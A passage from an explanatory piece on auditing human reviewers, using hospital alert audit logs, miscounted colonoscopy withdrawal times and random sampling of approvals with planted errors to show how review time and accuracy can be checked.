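Hospitals can already record some of this. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what primary care doctors did after opening 616 alerts that did not interrupt their work. The doctors went straight to the patient's record after 33.8% of the alerts. The rate was 28.1% for alerts that only gave information and 54.8% for those that recommended a medication, though only 31 alerts did so. Otherwise, doctors kept the alert on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. Logging only the time would not have shown whether a doctor was reading the alert or consulting the record.

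For the New Jersey debt-collection firm, a list of the documents reviewers opened would have been more useful than the four-second review time, because it would have shown that they had not opened the contracts behind the debt.

The organisation also has to check that review time is recorded correctly. In about 7% of the Israeli colonoscopies, the software failed to confirm when the camera had reached the far end of the bowel, and it usually counted almost the whole procedure as withdrawal. The median recorded withdrawal time for these examinations was 12.25 minutes, compared with 6.62 for the rest, although the procedures did not take longer overall. A supervisor who trusted the log would have credited the doctors with longer inspections than they had carried out.

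Later checks should include approvals as well as overrides, because an audit of overrides alone would miss the errors that reviewers accepted. Auditors should not know the review times when they judge the decisions, or they may look harder for mistakes in the fast ones. If they check 300 randomly chosen approvals and find six errors, the true error rate is probably between about 1% and 4%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a serious problem in a department, but the sample would usually include too few of any one reviewer's approvals to judge that person. Planted errors, like the fictitious threats that some airport systems insert into X-ray images, can supply more test cases.
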